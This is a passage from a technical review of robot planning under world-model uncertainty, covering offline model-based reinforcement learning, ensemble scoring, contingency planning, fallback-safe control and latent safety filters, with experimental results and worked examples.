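If this exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward. The policy therefore learns to avoid actions that lead there. HALT exists only during planning, so the real robot doesn't stop when it reaches an unknown state.

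The policies in Kidambi and colleagues' experiments then improved almost steadily, and their actual performance closely followed the pessimistic model's predictions. MOReL got the best result in 12 of 20 settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. But it couldn't make up for poor data. A simulated four-legged robot scored 3,663 with recordings from a half-trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from random actions.

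A gradual penalty allows a plan to pass briefly through unfamiliar states if the reward is high enough, whereas HALT does not. In the courtyard, a penalty might let the robot cross a narrow strip of new paving, but it can also hide a warning. Suppose the model assigns a value of 9 to both a routine crossing and the glossy one, and 6 to the detour, and the planner subtracts λ times the disagreement between models. Disagreement is 0.1 on routine paving and 1.0 on the glossy surface, so any λ between 3 and 30 gives the right choice in both cases. But if the rollout drifts back to familiar states, as Berger and colleagues observed, the average disagreement over 50 steps is only 0.136, and λ must be between 22 and 30. A HALT threshold of 0.5 would stop the rollout at its first step, before it could drift.

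Both methods depend on the uncertainty estimate. If every model in the ensemble confidently makes the same mistake, the planner applies no meaningful penalty and the rollout never reaches HALT.

### Scoring a plan with several models

An ensemble can also score each complete plan separately. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) did this for simulated driving, using several models trained to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. Their method, robust imitative planning, scores each path by its lowest or average log-likelihood across the models and chooses the path with the highest score.

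The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose three models each score the detour at 6, and score a route along the courtyard wall at 9, 9 and 4. A planner that uses the average would take the wall route, which averages 7.3. A planner that uses the worst case would take the detour, because the wall route's lowest score is 4.

Filos and colleagues trained their models in one simulated town and tested them on kinds of road that the town did not have. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

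| How the planner scored a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Best score from any model | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst score from any model | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using the best score worked especially badly on roundabouts, where it probably picked paths that one model badly overrated. Using the average score worked nearly as well as using the worst. This may be partly because the average is taken over logarithms, so a path that is almost impossible under one model gets a very low score even if the other models rate it highly. Even the most successful rule failed on most roundabouts. Caution helps a planner choose the best of the available paths, but it can't help much if every model's scores are wrong for all of them. Filos and colleagues also tested a version that asks an expert driver when the models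 disagree too much, which a later section covers.

### What later work changed

Later research challenged the idea that uncertainty penalties work by correcting for an inaccurate model. If they do, the penalties should become unnecessary as the model improves. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. This eliminated model error, so all the penalties fell to zero, but the methods failed completely on most tasks.

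The cause was the way these methods estimate reward beyond the end of a rollout. To limit the build-up of errors, they generate only a few steps and add a learned estimate Q of everything that follows. Training updates the estimate with

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy would take there. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a rollout. Training uses their values as targets for earlier states but never corrects them. Some of these values are too high by chance, the policy learns to seek them out, and the error spreads backwards. In these experiments the estimates grew so large that the model would have had to predict rewards of around 10⁸ to explain them, yet its predicted rewards stayed below 10.

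Sims and colleagues conclude that the earlier penalties had mostly suppressed this problem by accident. Their own method lowers uncertain Q-values instead, and it still worked with the true simulator. A planner that adds a learned value to the end of a short rollout therefore has to check that value too, because the plan's score can be far too high even when every step of the rollout is right.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, remove the penalty. They illustrate the drawback of caution with a choice between two slot machines. In the recorded data, one machine pays out half the time and the other was never played. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the known machine, even if the other is much better. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent to do well on average across an ensemble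 of possible models, and to use its own experience to work out which one it is facing. This agent tries the unknown machine a few times and then settles on the better one. It earns slightly less than the cautious agent if the unknown machine is worse, but much more if that machine is better.

Their full method, NEUBAY, uses uncertainty to decide where to end a rollout, but not to reduce the reward. Its rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. Long rollouts reduce the problem that Sims and colleagues found, because the learned value at the end counts for less. With γ = 0.99, that value has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it beat the best previous results on seven. It did best on poor data, where copying recorded behaviour helps little.

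Long rollouts need an uncertainty measure that stays informative, and Berger and colleagues did not find one in latent models that learn from images. But NEUBAY's models predict the simulated robot's state directly, and disagreement remained high in a similar comparison by Berger and colleagues. The slot machines also involve no irreversible harm, since a bad pull wastes only one round, whereas a bad crossing can destroy the robot. Averaging over models can still favor caution. If one model in five predicts that the robot will tip over and the others predict success, the crossing is worth 0 on average, so the robot should take the detour.

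The 2020 methods remain in use, often in modified form. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a framework that can combine MOReL's early stopping with MOPO's penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it reaches an unknown state, and gives zero further reward instead of a large negative one. Ending the rollout this way deters an agent only if it expects to gain by continuing. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include expert behaviour.

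### Switching to a closer goal

If no plan for the original goal looks reliable, the agent can choose an easier one. *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids* (Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2026) tests a check that switches to an easier goal before the first action. The paper uses LeWorldModel, a world model with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts latent states instead of images.

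The check measures how strongly the output of each part of the network responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian matrix records these responses, and the sum of its rows is a vector called the centroid. Walker and colleagues looked for cases where the encoder represented the goal correctly but the predictor did not respond to it. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On the block-pushing task Push-T, they flagged scores below 0.997. They set this threshold without examples of failure, and it raised no false alarms on in-distribution episodes.

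In this experiment, "OOD" meant the goal was 75 steps away instead of 25. The greater distance cut the planner's success rate on Push-T from 88.0% to 18.8%. The check flagged 72 of 250 episodes, or 29%, and all 72 failed to reach the original goal. When the planner aimed for a goal 50 steps away instead, 26.4% of the flagged episodes succeeded. This raised the combined success rate across all 250 episodes to 26.4% as well.

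But the combined rate counts reaching an easier, closer goal as success. None of the flagged episodes reached the original goal, so the success rate for that goal did not improve. The closer goal may still be a useful place to stop and plan again, but Walker and colleagues did not report whether the planner could go on from there to the original one.

Part of the gain came simply from making the task easier. Giving closer goals to the same number of randomly chosen episodes raised the combined rate to 22.8%. Easier goals alone account for 4.0 points of the increase, and choosing the right episodes accounts for 3.6, which is less than the variation between runs. The choice of episodes mattered more in TwoRoom, a navigation task, where the rate rose from 34.8% to 38.4% when closer goals went to random episodes and to 48.0% with the check.

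The check can show that a plan is likely to fail, but it doesn't help find a better one. Adding the score to the planner's objective gave no clear gain, because the score depends on the current observation and is the same for every sequence of actions. A simpler signal, the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, predicted failure almost as well on the distant Push-T goals (AUROC 0.947, against 0.960 for the best centroid score). The results cover one family of models and two tasks, with no unfamiliar objects or surfaces.

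### Plans that branch

The methods described so far produce one sequence of actions. A branching plan starts with actions that suit several possible futures, and the agent chooses the rest after an observation. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb can ease off the accelerator, then brake if the pedestrian steps out or speed up again if they stay put. Easing off has little downside in either case.

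A branching plan must prescribe the same action for two futures if the agent won't be able to tell them apart when it reaches the branch. Otherwise, the planner will value the plan as if the agent had information it won't have. On a flagged courtyard surface, it would value the plan at 9.5, as if the robot had already taken a perfect look. Without a further look, the robot's best choice is the detour, worth 6.

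Researchers had already applied this structure to driving. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* cites two examples. LookOut (2021), a planner for self-driving cars, branches over several predicted traffic scenes. Branch model predictive control (2022) prepares a plan for each scenario but requires all the plans to begin with the same control actions.

### Contingent Latent Planning

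*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* adds branching to planning with LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images. Its method, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), leaves the model unchanged and adds three components, each of which addresses a fault in the original planner. That planner predicts one future per plan and scores it by how close the final latent state is to the goal.

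Two examples illustrate the faults. Both measure time in steps of five actions each.

- **Ice:** The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses ice, where the agent has a 50% chance of falling through and getting stuck for the rest of a 50-step episode. Its expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps. A detour takes 20.
- **Locked door:** Two doors lead to the goal in 10 steps each, but one of them is locked. An agent that picks the wrong door needs 8 more steps, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 extra steps, for a total of 12.

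The original planner crosses the ice because it predicts only the average of the two outcomes. The paper proves that more search can't fix this. It constructs two environments with the same average prediction, one with a hazard and one without. A planner that uses only the average must behave the same way in both, so it loses time in at least one. With the numbers from the ice example, it loses at least 10 steps across the two.

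CoLaP's first component is a sampler that generates eight possible futures for each plan. At every step, it adds a random correction to the world model's prediction and feeds the result back in. The sampler learns these corrections from 5,000 recorded episodes that were not used to train the world model. The model's errors are smaller on its training data, so a sampler trained on that data would underestimate how much real outcomes vary.

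The second component replaces distance with an estimate d(z, z′) of the steps needed to get from latent state z to latent state z′. Training raises this estimate for randomly chosen pairs of states but keeps it at or below 1 for states that are one step apart in the data. Falling through the ice takes one step, so the estimate for falling stays at or below 1. No recorded episode shows an agent climbing back out, so the estimate for the return grows until it reaches a cap of 50. The planner can therefore learn that a fall is irreversible without anyone labelling it as a failure. An estimate that was the same in both directions could not show this, because it would treat a fallen agent as at most one step farther from the goal than before the fall.

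The third component lets the plan branch. Each candidate consists of a main plan and an alternative that begins with the same one or two steps. The planner sorts the eight predicted futures into two groups by how similar their latent states are at the branch, because the agent may be unable to tell similar states apart. Each group then follows whichever continuation gives it the lower total time. If J_k is the time to the goal in future k, the value of the branching plan is

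V = (1/8) Σ over groups of min{Σ J_k(main plan), Σ J_k(alternative)},

where the inner sums run over the futures in a group. The planner chooses the pair of plans with the lowest V. It carries out the first two steps of the main plan, observes the result and plans again, so it never executes the alternative directly.

Replanning alone would not solve the locked-door problem. A fixed plan that visits the switch and then goes to one particular door takes 2 + 14 = 16 steps on average, which is worse than guessing. A planner that considers only fixed plans would therefore never visit the switch, even though it could plan again after seeing it. Branching lets the planner count the value of the information from the switch in advance.

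### Results on nine tasks

The paper tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks. Seven had an irreversible hazard, with a 50% chance of failure in a typical crossing. The table compares CoLaP with LeWorldModel's original planner and with the best of three policies that learned directly from the recorded data and did no planning.

| Task | Original planner | CoLaP | Best policy without planning |
|---|---|---|---|
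| Walk past a patch of ice | 75.0% | 99.5% | 67.0% |
| Choose between a cracked and a safe doorway | 39.0% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Walk while random pushes disturb the agent | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Find out which door is locked | 0% | 71.0% | 7.0% |
| Move an arm past a thin hazard | 60.5% | 92.0% | 78.0% |
| Move an arm past a wider hazard | 57.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| Push a block that can fall into a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% | 42.0% |
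| Push a block when the pusher can fall in | 46.0% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| Carry a cube over a hole | 0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |

On average, CoLaP succeeded in 66.8% of attempts and the original planner in 45.4%. The improvement didn't come from spending more time on each plan. On four of the tasks, a planner with a single predicted future averaged 59.6% success, which rose to 61.8% when it was given about 20 times as many candidate plans. CoLaP averaged 81.4% on the same tasks.

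CoLaP did badly on the last three tasks, in which the robot had to move an object. Even when the researchers switched the hazards off, the planner with one predicted future solved only 19.5% of the tasks with a block and a pit, and none of the cube tasks. In the cube task, the robot's arm filled most of the image, so the latent state barely changed when the cube moved. The planner dropped the cube and matched the arm's position in the goal image. In the task where the block could fall into the pit, the safe route first led away from the goal, and the planner looked only five steps ahead. Scoring futures better can't make up for a latent state that leaves out the object or a search that stops too early.

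The researchers also removed each component in turn on four tasks where hazards were the main difficulty. The full method averaged 91.4% success. Without sampled futures the average fell to 70.1%, and without the time estimate it fell to 63.4%. Removing branching lowered success by only 1.0 to 4.0 points per task, to an average of 88.9%. The hazards in these tasks gave no warning, so the agent could not have observed anything that would have changed its plan in time. The paper proves more generally that branching helps only if the agent can learn something useful before the irreversible outcome.

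The locked-door task does provide such an observation. With the true simulator and true times in place of the learned model and time estimate, branching raised success from 59.0% to 87.0%. The branching planner visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes, while the planner without branching never visited it. On the ice task, both planners succeeded in every episode.

With the learned model, the same comparison on the locked-door task gave 59.0% without branching and 71.0% with it, a smaller gain. Even this may overstate the benefit. In its main results, the paper reports an average of 60.0% for CoLaP without branching, using eight futures. But on four tasks, the figures are identical to the appendix's figures for 32 futures, which did worse than eight in this comparison. Using the eight-future figures for those tasks would raise the average without branching to 63.9% and reduce the advantage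 of branching across all nine tasks from 6.8 points to about 3. The locked-door figure without branching may have the same problem.

Eight futures are also too few to show an uncommon hazard reliably. Eight accurate samples will almost always include a failure if a crossing has a 50% chance of failing, but at the 12% risk of a flagged courtyard, they will miss it 36% of the time (0.88⁸ ≈ 0.36). The robot would need 24 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. CoLaP draws new samples each time it plans, so it may still notice the hazard later, but the robot may already be on the ice by then.

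### When the branches omit the real outcome

All nine tasks test chance outcomes that the model had a good opportunity to learn. The recorded data contained many failures. For example, the arm broke in 21.6% of the training episodes for the wider hazard. The researchers also used the simulator's records to ensure that half of the sampler's training examples came from situations where a random outcome could occur next. A delivery company is unlikely to have so many recordings of its robots falling over.

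In one test, the researchers did change the probability of failure in a crossing after training, raising or lowering it without retraining anything. When they raised it from 50% to 75%, CoLaP's success rate fell from 99.5% to 93.5% on the ice task and from 92.0% to 87.5% on the thin-hazard task. The method therefore doesn't need exact probabilities. But the hazard still looked the same and had the same effect, so the model could still generate the right possible outcomes.

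If a model has learned only from dry and wet stone, every future it samples may show the robot getting across the ice, and drawing 1,000 samples instead of 24 won't help. Branching won't help either, since all the branches start from the same mistaken set of outcomes. If no predicted future shows a fall, testing the surface looks like a waste of time. The time estimate is also unreliable here. It is trained to identify states that are hard to leave using recordings of agents getting stuck in them, and there are no such recordings of a robot lying on its side on ice.

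An ensemble of models can include outcomes that a single model leaves out. If one model predicts a slip, the planner can give that future its own branch and look for an observation that would confirm it. The cautious scoring rules of Filos and colleagues and the averaging of Ni and colleagues can also benefit from the added outcomes, but none of these methods helps if every model omits the slip.

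A designer can prepare for an outcome the model didn't predict, without knowing what it will be, by adding a branch for when the next observation matches none of the predictions. The robot would compare what it observes with its predicted futures and abandon the plan if even the closest one is too far off. This works only if the prediction error appears while the robot can still turn back, so the opening actions must be reversible.

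Suppose the courtyard robot's model gives the crossing a value of 9, but there is a 10% chance that the surface is slippery in a way the model doesn't represent. If the robot commits to the whole crossing and tips over when the surface is slippery, the plan is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 40 = 4.1, which is less than the detour. If the robot instead rolls one metre onto the surface, detects any unexpected slip and can still back off to take the detour for a total of 5, the plan is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. The first metre may itself be dangerous, but this plan is still better than the detour as long as the robot tips over there on fewer than about 58% of slippery surfaces.

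A planner that relies only on its model won't account for this advantage. If the model predicts no slips, a plan that leaves room to back off scores no better than one that doesn't, and it scores worse if it takes longer. The designer therefore has to build the requirement to leave room into the planner, or enforce it with a separate component that can override the plan.

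## Overriding the plan with a safe fallback

A component that overrides the plan needs a fallback, such as braking, retreating or landing. The fallback must work from wherever the robot is when the alarm comes. At the edge of the glossy courtyard, the robot can back away, but in the middle of a sheet of ice, backing away may be as dangerous as going on. If the robot starts looking for a safe response only after an alarm, there may no longer be one available.

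### Why stopping is not always safe

The distance an agent needs to stop may depend on what its model got wrong. A robot moving at speed v needs a distance of about v²/(2μg) to brake, where μ is the coefficient of friction between its wheels and the ground and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, it stops within 9 centimetres on dry stone (μ = 0.6) but needs about a metre on ice (μ = 0.05). If it is on ice but plans for dry stone, and starts braking 30 centimetres before a flight of steps, it will slide over the edge.

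Where the robot stops also matters, as in the earlier example of a drone landing on a busy road. A driverless taxi that halts in traffic can itself become a hazard, which the next section covers.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) require every action to leave a safe fallback available. They consider robots that use a neural network to estimate part of their state from camera images. If the network fails, the robot can still rely on some simpler measurements. For example, a drone may lose its position estimate but still measure its orientation and velocity.

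The fallback must end in a recovery set, a set of safe states in which the robot can remain using only those trusted measurements. Let f(x, a, w) be the state that follows x when the robot takes action a under a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. Let g(x) be the trusted measurements and π_R a recovery policy that uses nothing else. Then X_R is a recovery set if

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every w within known limits.

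A drone meets this condition if it has landed in an empty field and keeps its motors off, or if it is high enough to keep climbing into open air.

The normal controller replans after every step, a scheme called model predictive control (MPC). At each step, Fallback-Safe MPC computes a normal plan and a fallback plan, which must both begin with the same action. The fallback plan must stay within the safety limits and end in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for any wind within its limits and any vision error within a stated tolerance.

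Because the two plans share their first action, the robot can take that action and still follow the rest of the fallback plan to the recovery set. If an alarm comes at the next step, it can do this without using its vision again. If no alarm comes, it computes a new pair of plans. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot stays within the safety limits as long as a fallback exists at the start and the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first vision error beyond the tolerance.

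To meet the condition on the monitor, they use a version of Luo and colleagues' conformal method for limiting missed dangers. From each calibration run in which the vision fails, they take only the anomaly score at the first intolerable error, because steps within a run are correlated. As before, the guarantee weakens if later failures differ from the recorded ones.

Two drone simulations show what goes wrong without a planned fallback. In the first, a drone lost its vision while landing. A controller designed as if vision would never fail crashed, while Fallback-Safe MPC aborted the landing and flew away. In the second, the drone had to cross a strip where landing was unsafe, such as a road. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed down before the strip so that the drone could still land on the near side until it found a plan that could reach the far side. A controller that computed a fallback only after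 the vision failed had to crash-land on the strip. Both simulations assumed a perfect monitor.

Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's vision network had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a halt. After 100 calibration runs, they ran 900 tests. With the permitted miss rate set to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would have failed without it. The other stops were unnecessary, and the method has no way to resume normal operation after a stop.

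The proof also assumes that f and the limits on the disturbance are correct. Ice under the wheels may violate this assumption, though rain on the camera does not. A robot that computes its braking distance for dry stone can slide past its recovery set on ice even if its monitor is perfect.

### Finding a place to go

A designer can specify the recovery set for a runway in advance, but this is much harder for a drone over a city, where a roof that was empty yesterday may have people on it today. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which uses models that handle both images and text to find fallback locations during the flight. It does the slow reasoning while the flight is normal and stores the results for an emergency.

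The designer supplies general strategies, such as landing a drone on an empty flat roof. A vision-language model periodically marks suitable points in the camera image, and the drone saves their coordinates. A reasoning model lists dangers the surroundings might contain, such as people or high temperatures. A text-embedding model, which places phrases with similar meanings close together, then measures how close a description of the nearby objects is to each danger. A place counts as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all descriptions of known safe scenes are. In a room under construction, a legged robot using this test accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder.

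After an alarm, a planner looks for a route τ to one of the saved locations that keeps the worst danger along the way as low as possible:

min over τ of max over h and x in τ of θ_h(x).

Here h is a danger, such as collision, and θ_h(x) is positive if position x is too close to it. If θ_h is positive even for the best route the planner finds, it tries another location or strategy.

On the drone's onboard computer, marking landing points took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning the route took 1.3 seconds on average.

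The safety check had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe scenes) of 0.97 for boats, 0.90 for road vehicles and 0.90 for the legged robot. Reasoning models asked directly about each scene reached at most 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87. But the best embedding model was different for each robot. The one that scored 0.97 for boats scored only 0.73 for the legged robot, where it missed 41% of unsafe scenes. A designer would need labelled examples of danger to choose a model.

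In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe route for a drone to a roof in more than 90% of trials. It failed only when every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner that avoided only physical obstacles took the drone too close to hazards such as a rooftop party, and one that stayed 4 metres away from every object often found no route. In a hardware test, a drone landed on a roof garden and avoided roofs with a fire or construction work.

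Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, FORTRESS does not restrict normal flight to keep a landing place within reach. At 10 metres per second, a drone travels 13 metres during the 1.3 seconds of planning, and the safety check may then rule out every roof the drone can still reach. The method also treats dangers as fixed areas and does not account for wind or slippery ground.

### A safety filter on a world model

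Both methods require a known model of how the robot moves. For tasks such as pulling a block from a tower, a designer may have only a learned world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds on a safety filter that learns from the world model's rollouts. The filter checks each action the robot's usual policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones with a fallback action.

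The first ingredient is a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent state z is a failure and positive otherwise. A classifier learns it from recordings labelled as safe or failed. The filter then learns a safety value,

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the next latent state the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does everything it can to avoid failure. A car speeding towards a wall has not failed yet, so its margin is positive. But if neither braking nor steering can prevent the crash, V is already negative.

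Under the override rule, the robot carries out the proposed action if the predicted safety value after it, V(z′), exceeds a small threshold δ. Otherwise, the robot takes the action with the highest predicted safety value. The filter can therefore override the proposed action before a failure becomes unavoidable, provided the world model's predictions are right.

Seo and colleagues show how a wrong prediction makes this rule fail. A simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but none of the training data show it entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts a path into the rectangle, the imagined car jumps out of it to a safe position. The filter therefore classifies driving into the rectangle as safe. Berger and colleagues found a similar drift back to familiar states, but in Seo and colleagues' system it also corrupts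 the fallback, because the filter learns its evasive actions from the same imagined rollouts.

### Treating disagreement as a failure

UNISafe, the filter Seo and colleagues propose, treats an uncertain prediction as a failure in its own right. It replaces the margin with

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where u is the ensemble disagreement about the step that led to z, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if disagreement exceeds ε. The safety value then carries this warning back to earlier states, so the robot learns to steer away before it reaches the unfamiliar region. Like MOReL's HALT state, the minimum also prevents later steps from hiding an early warning.

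To measure disagreement, UNISafe uses a variant of the mutual information described earlier, with a form of entropy that is quick to compute. The car experiments used conformal calibration to choose ε so that, in at least 95% of familiar runs, disagreement would exceed ε on no more than 5% of steps.

Seo and colleagues compared this measure with others in a test where the car's 1,000 training runs never entered the failure region. The researchers knew the true dynamics, so they could work out which states were really safe.

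| Detector and threshold | Safe states identified | Unsafe states identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's disagreement, calibrated | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% | 0.71 |
| Same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% | 0.90 |
| Spread of the ensemble's average predictions | 88% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Largest predicted noise | 78% | 88% | 0.83 |
| Density of latent state and action | 98% | 87% | 0.92 |
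| Density of latent state alone | 99% | 56% | 0.77 |

Raising the threshold was far more harmful than lowering it. Raising it increased the share of unsafe states the filter missed from 5% to 57%, while lowering it reduced the share of safe states the filter recognized by only 8 percentage points. The last row shows the effect of the imagined jump, after which the latent state looks familiar and a detector that ignores the action does not flag it.

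This test suits UNISafe because the failure region was deliberately made unfamiliar. In a second car experiment, some unfamiliar states were harmless because the car could safely leave the mapped area. To keep the filter from being too cautious, Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty there using the car's true position, information that a robot in an unfamiliar courtyard doesn't have.

### UNISafe on blocks and towers

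In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table gives the results over 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incompletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Safety filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe using the spread of average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
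| UNISafe using density | 66% | 24% | 10% |

UNISafe halved the unfiltered policy's failures and raised its success rate. It overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter without uncertainty. The version using the spread of average predictions had slightly fewer failures but many more incompletions, probably because it also reacted to ordinary randomness. If an incompletion counts as zero, that version is better only when a failure is more than nine times as bad as a success is good.

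Even with a filter, the robot still has to decide whether to start the task. If a success is worth 10 and a failure −40, as in the courtyard example, an attempt is worth −10.6 on average with no filter, −5.2 with the filter that ignores uncertainty and −0.8 with UNISafe, so not starting would be better in all three cases.

Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded command sequences on a real robot arm, all of which had knocked over a tower of Jenga blocks. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter that ignores uncertainty and in 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe also kept working when the target block changed colour, because disagreement stayed below the threshold.

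If disagreement is too high even for the fallback action, UNISafe halts the robot and asks for human help. Halting is usually safe for a robot arm beside a tower. But UNISafe doesn't check that the robot halts in a recovery set, so the same rule could be dangerous on a drone.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, test the assumption that disagreement rises when the model is wrong. They trained a world model of a steered car on 1,500 ordinary runs, then added a slippery patch that made the car 1.5 times as fast. Prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch, but disagreement hardly changed and stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Khan and Šiljak found the same pattern on their slippery floor.

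The alternative that Cao and Bansal propose keeps the learned safety value but applies it more cautiously after prediction errors. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It encodes the new observation and measures the one-step prediction error.
2. It uses the recent errors to choose a radius q. Adaptive conformal inference, described earlier, widens the radius after errors that exceed it.
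3. It predicts the next state ẑ_{t+1} for the proposed action.
4. It searches for the lowest safety value within that radius, V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ_{t+1}‖ ≤ min(q, q_max).
5. It overrides the action if V̄ ≤ δ.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, the threshold is 0.15, and the lowest value found falls by 0.3 per unit of radius. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.35 and the robot proceeds. If recent errors expand the radius to 1.5, the lowest value is 0.05 and the filter overrides the plan, even though the model's prediction is the same.

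The cap q_max limits the search to states reasonably close to the prediction. A very large radius would include states that make no physical sense, so the filter would reject almost everything. At the start of a run, when there are few errors to learn from, the filter uses the full radius q_max and is most cautious.

On the slippery patch, this filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. UNISafe and two other filters, including ACoFi, did not. ACoFi adjusts its threshold when the safety value is inconsistent with the value predicted one step later. Its signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, because both values came from the same wrong model.

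Cao and Bansal also prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it is loose over short runs. For a 100-step run with the settings from their arm simulation, it guarantees only that, with 95% probability, the error exceeds the radius on at most 47% of steps. The bound covers prediction errors, not accidents, so they make no formal claim that the robot is safe.

### Fewer failures, but more stalling

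In the arm simulation, the robot had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the model's predictions worse by changing the length of its time step or feeding it delayed images. Under these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled before finishing because UNISafe's disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold and triggered the fallback. The error-based filter had somewhat more failures but the highest success rate.

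They argue that a stall is less serious than a failure because the robot and its surroundings remain intact and someone can try again. That holds for a globe and a vase, but would not for a drone whose battery is running down. Their filter also led to more unfinished runs after the changes, partly because the usual policy had not learned to resume from where the fallback left the arm.

The hardware test consisted of 480 runs in which an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded commands, half of which had originally succeeded and half failed, under three conditions:

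- **Familiar throws:** All the filters prevented a substantial number of failures.
- **Sudden, forceful throws:** The error-based filter and UNISafe both prevented many failures, while the other two filters mostly did not. UNISafe recognised the jerk as an unfamiliar action.
- **Delayed images:** The error-based filter still prevented many failures. The best of the other filters prevented half as many, and in an example run UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold.

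These replays could not reveal the kind of stalling seen in the simulation, because the commands were fixed in advance. The delayed images also favour a filter based on prediction error, since a delay directly increases the mismatch between prediction and observation. It is less clear how the two filters would compare on a new object or surface.

### Why a filter rejects safe actions

Cao and Bansal suspect that UNISafe stalled because contact with objects makes the ensemble disagree more often. The latent state can also cause stalling. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that if a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, a filter must treat them alike, so it can avoid the unsafe one only by rejecting the safe one too.

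The experiment used a ball in a simulated maze with a randomly placed block, and the fallback was to brake. An action counted as safe only if the ball could carry it out and then brake without touching anything, so the filter had to learn to predict whether braking would still work after the action. The experiment included three filters, each calibrated to miss 2% of unsafe actions. One used the world model's latent state, one used a latent state trained to predict both movement and safety, and one had a separate encoder trained only on safety.

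| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but it hit the walls a few more times than with the other filters. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state could not separate any of the pairs, although the block was visible in the images. The filter with its own encoder separated 86% of them.

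The filter on the world model's latent state met its calibration target, a miss rate of about 2% overall, but accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Lowering its threshold would have stopped the ball even more often without helping the filter detect the block. The results come from one maze and one world model, but they suggest checking what the latent state contains before adjusting a filter that stalls the agent.

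### Acting before or after the first error

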